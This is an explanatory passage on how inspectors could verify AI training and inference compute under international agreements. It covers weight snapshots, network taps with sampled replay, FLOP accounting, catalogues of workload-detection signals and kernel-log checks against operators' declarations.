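A scheme from 2023 ties the record to the weights themselves. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes how an inspector could check a training run after the event:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses the work and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. It stores a hash of the copy where the owner can't change it, and the owner keeps the copy.
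2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the data in order, and checkpoints, or full sets of weights saved at intervals.
3. The inspector selects chips at random from a register, checks them for tampering and reads the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer supplies the transcript of the run that produced those weights.
5. On a small cluster that both sides trust, they choose a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. They start from the earlier one, repeat the training steps and compare the result with the later one.
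6. If the transcript passes, the cluster checks it against the rules, for example on total computation or the type of data.

The comparison in step 5 allows for small rounding differences. If W is the later checkpoint and W′ is the result of repeating the steps, the test is:

‖W − W′‖ < ε

Here ε is a small tolerance that depends on the number of steps and the hardware.

The weights identify a training run because they depend on the data and settings that produced them. Shavit notes that one chip's share of a model could take far more than 2^1,000,000 different values even with each weight rounded to a single bit, so a match is practically never a coincidence. The hospital and the drone unit in the earlier example would have matching kernel logs but different weights. To pass the drone model off as the hospital's, a developer would need a believable series of training steps on hospital letters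 that ended at the drone model's weights.

Different programs keep their weights in different parts of memory. To find the weights, Shavit suggests logging the compiled code that ran on the chip and matching it to the developer's source code.

The inspector needs to catch only one chip from a forbidden run. Shavit assumes that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, which gives it a 95% chance of saving at least one in a month. If a year-long run uses a share q of the developer's chips, the number of inspections a year, n, needed for a 90% chance of catching it is given by:

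1 − (1 − 0.95q)^n ≥ 0.9

If a developer has 100,000 H100s, a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP would occupy at least 4,000 of them, so about 60 inspections would be enough. A run of 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP could fit on 82 chips and would take nearly 3,000 inspections, so the method works best for the largest runs. Shavit estimates that about 230 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021, could look for runs of 10^25 FLOP among ten million chips worldwide.

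The main unsolved problem is forgery. Researchers had already fooled earlier versions of the checkpoint test, and a developer forging a transcript knows the true one and may be willing to use more computation on the fake than on the original run. Shavit suggests making developers commit to their data and settings before training starts. That is difficult in reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of the data during training. Shavit also found no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network or doing other work such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. The more recent detectors based on power and telemetry could help tell these workloads apart.

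Later proposals extended the idea from training to inference. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also combines re-running with compute accounting. The operator declares all large-scale work, the inspector checks samples of it, and the declared total has to match an estimate based on sensors outside the chips. Repeated forward passes make this comparison less certain. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a developer declares a run of 10^25 FLOP, but the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. The developer could claim that the difference was repeated work when it was used for something else.

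### Network taps and sampled replay

Shavit's scheme depends on the chip's firmware to take honest snapshots. A 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute avoids this by recording what goes in and out of the servers. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes that the two sides are rival states and that neither trusts the other's chips. The design works as follows:

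1. Devices called network taps copy the traffic in and out of a group of AI servers. They hash it and send only the hashes to the inspecting state, while the operator stores the traffic.
2. The operator keeps a list of what each stretch of traffic was, such as the answer to a particular request.
3. The inspecting state later picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside the data center.
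4. Each side has its own computers there. They reassemble the data, repeat the declared calculation with the declared model and compare the output with the recorded one.
5. They also check whether the work complied with the rules, for example whether the model was on an approved list.
6. If the computers agree, a short verdict in a fixed format leaves the data center.

The hashes commit the operator to a record before the operator knows which parts the inspectors will check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a design for a gateway that could do the hashing, and leaves others to decide which workloads to allow.

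Kernels matter here because the replay has to give exactly the same result, and different kernels can round differently. The operator therefore has to declare the software versions and any custom kernels, along with the chip type, weights, batch size and how it divided the model among chips.

A few thousand random checks can rule out widespread cheating. If a share p of the requests break the rules, the chance that n random checks all miss them is (1 − p)^n. After 3,000 clean checks, the inspecting state can be 95% confident that p is below about 0.1%, however many requests there were. But in Cankaya's example of a fleet with 200,000 GPUs, which handles about 17 billion requests a day, 0.1% is 17 million requests a day. That many violations might be tolerable under a rule about which models a company may serve, but not under a ban on designing weapons.

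When Cankaya posted *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that exact replay would force developers to freeze their whole software stack. Cankaya replied that common inference programs already give identical results under fixed conditions. The critic accepted this for inference but not for training, and Cankaya suggested starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. Network traffic is also harder to tap during training, because far more data moves between servers. The design doesn't try to find secret data centers, which Cankaya considers a separate problem.

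### How one catalogue rates the signals

Scher and Thiergart's November 2024 catalogue gives rough ratings of how feasible it would be to develop each method of distinguishing training from inference. The ratings assume that a well-resourced state is trying to cheat.

| Signal or method | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
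| Chip readings compared with a supervised baseline | High | Under 2 years |
| How busy the chip is | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Power draw alone | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Traffic within a server | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Changes to weights in memory | Medium | Under 3 years |
| List of permitted operations | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Number format | Low | Under 1 year |
| Number of chips in a job | Low | Under 1 year |
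| List of banned operations | Low | 2–15 years |

Scher and Thiergart give a low rating to a list of banned operations, which fits the earlier evidence that developers can build a backward pass from ordinary kernels. They say that blocking the backward pass "may be impossible" and would probably mean forcing developers to use approved libraries. They rate a list of permitted operations higher. Their narrow example is code approved for running one Llama model on one type of server.

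Limits on data flow work well because large training runs need fast connections among many chips. An inspector could divide a data center into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. A request with 6,000 tokens of text takes about 24 kilobytes at four bytes per token, while the gradients of an eight-billion-parameter model take 16 gigabytes per update. The inspector could check the wiring with visits and cameras, without seeing any code. However, the limits would hamper image and video services, and better methods of training over slow connections could make the limits ineffective. The limits also wouldn't stop groups of chips that only generate answers for reinforcement learning, since those groups send text.

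The catalogue may understate how useful power draw is for detecting training. Scher and Thiergart thought a state could disguise training with a slowdown of perhaps 20%. In Gargiulo and Kulp's later experiments on single GPUs, disguises caused larger slowdowns and the detector still caught most of them.

### Matching records to rules

The table compares four possible rules.

| Rule | What kernel identity adds | What else an inspector needs | Privacy cost | Hardware cost |
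|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training FLOP | Very little | Operation totals from every chip, and links between runs | Low if only totals leave the site | Low with a trusted cloud company, high otherwise |
| Inference only | A warning if training kernels appear | Limits on data flow, or power readings | Low, but a supervised baseline requires access to code | Moderate: network equipment, sensors and cameras |
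| Approved models only | Signs of different software or, sometimes, layer widths | Hashes of weights, and sampled replay | High: weights and users' text enter the audit | High: taps, storage and audit computers |
| No prohibited end use | Almost nothing | Data, users' text, customer records and interviews | Highest | Low for interviews, high for sampling text |

**FLOP cap.** A cloud company can estimate a customer's total without looking at any kernels. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the formula:

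FLOP = peak speed × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

The cloud companies would have to share their totals to catch a customer who divided a run among them.

Developers who own their chips could misreport every number in the formula. Petrie and Aarne's answer is a count that travels with the data:

1. Each guarantee processor starts a new session at zero and counts its chip's operations.
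2. When the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches a list of every session that could have contributed to it, with the count for each.
3. The receiving processor merges this list with its own and keeps the higher count for each session.
4. The total for a finished model is the sum of the counts on its list.

Separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. A single running total would add the returned 3,000 to the first chip's 2,000 and give 5,000. The list gives the correct total of 3,000. Unlike separate kernel logs, it also shows which chips worked on the same model.

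To catch developers who resume a run from saved weights, Petrie and Aarne suggest that large amounts of incoming data should require either an auditor's explanation or a long wait. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month wait, reaching 10^27 FLOP in stages would take at least 30 months.

The main drawback is the hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the traffic on an H100's fast connections would take the equivalent of about 3% of its computing power. They expect new chips with the design built in to take roughly four to eight years to displace older chips in frontier development, though add-on devices could arrive sooner. In April 2026, Ansari judged NVIDIA's existing secure mode better suited to checking tasks on a single GPU than to verifying a whole frontier training run.

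**Inference only.** The absence of training kernels proves little, so a short inspection is better used to record the supervised baseline described in the catalogue. This method works like Kimpson's monitor but uses network activity as well as power. An inspector reads the code during the reference recording to confirm what is running, and must read it again whenever the service changes substantially.

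To verify a rule that allows only approved models, an inspector has to check the weights, because a fine-tuned copy can run on exactly the same kernels as the approved original. Cankaya's replay checks them indirectly, since a model with different weights would usually give different outputs. The inspecting state never receives the weights or the users' text, but both have to enter the audit computers, including the one it controls. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the AI hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

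**No prohibited end use.** Baker and colleagues suggest that some limits on military AI could be rules about training data, such as a ban on weapons data. They add that small models are often enough for narrow military tasks, and their methods are not designed to monitor small-scale work. Cankaya proposes having AI inspectors read samples of users' text to look for fraud, covert influence campaigns or help with biological weapons. Critics on LessWrong replied that the inspectors would raise so many false alarms that a cheater could hide among them. Even inspectors that made no mistakes would see only what passed through the model, not the facts about customers and exporters that American export rules depend on. Interviews and whistleblower programs could provide those facts with little new technology, but Baker and colleagues warn that their success depends on how many people know about the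 violation and how loyal they are.

### A kernel log as a check on a declaration

A kernel log is more useful when the operator has already declared the work, because the inspector then only needs to decide whether the log fits that declaration. Two of Baker and colleagues' research problems use kernels this way. One is to use software with access to kernels and memory to verify a workload's code. The other is to use data passing between chips, including kernels, to verify that a cluster ran only what the operator claimed.

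An operator might declare that a GPU is serving one user with Cohere's 30-billion-parameter model and its megakernel. The inspector could then run the same software on a reference machine and record the kernel hashes. An unfamiliar hash in the operator's log would mean the declaration is wrong or out of date. If the log also includes run counts, the inspector can compare them with data from the network tap. If the megakernel runs once per token, an hour of continuous output at Cohere's 292 tokens a second should take about 1.05 million runs, and a log with twice as many would need an explanation. If the GPU serves several users at once, one run can produce a token for each, so the inspector would also need the batch sizes.

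Checking kernel hashes takes much less computation than repeating the calculations, so an inspector could check the hashes on every chip and repeat the calculations only for a small sample. The check also reveals less than an audit of weights or users' text. Hashes don't expose the code of a developer's custom kernels, but they show when the software changes, and anyone can recognise the hashes of kernels from public libraries.

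The log has to come from a component that the operator can't alter, or the operator could copy the expected hashes. Even an accurate log would match if the operator switched to a fine-tuned copy of the model, so the inspector would have to pick a random sample of the work to replay, including work from chips whose logs look normal.
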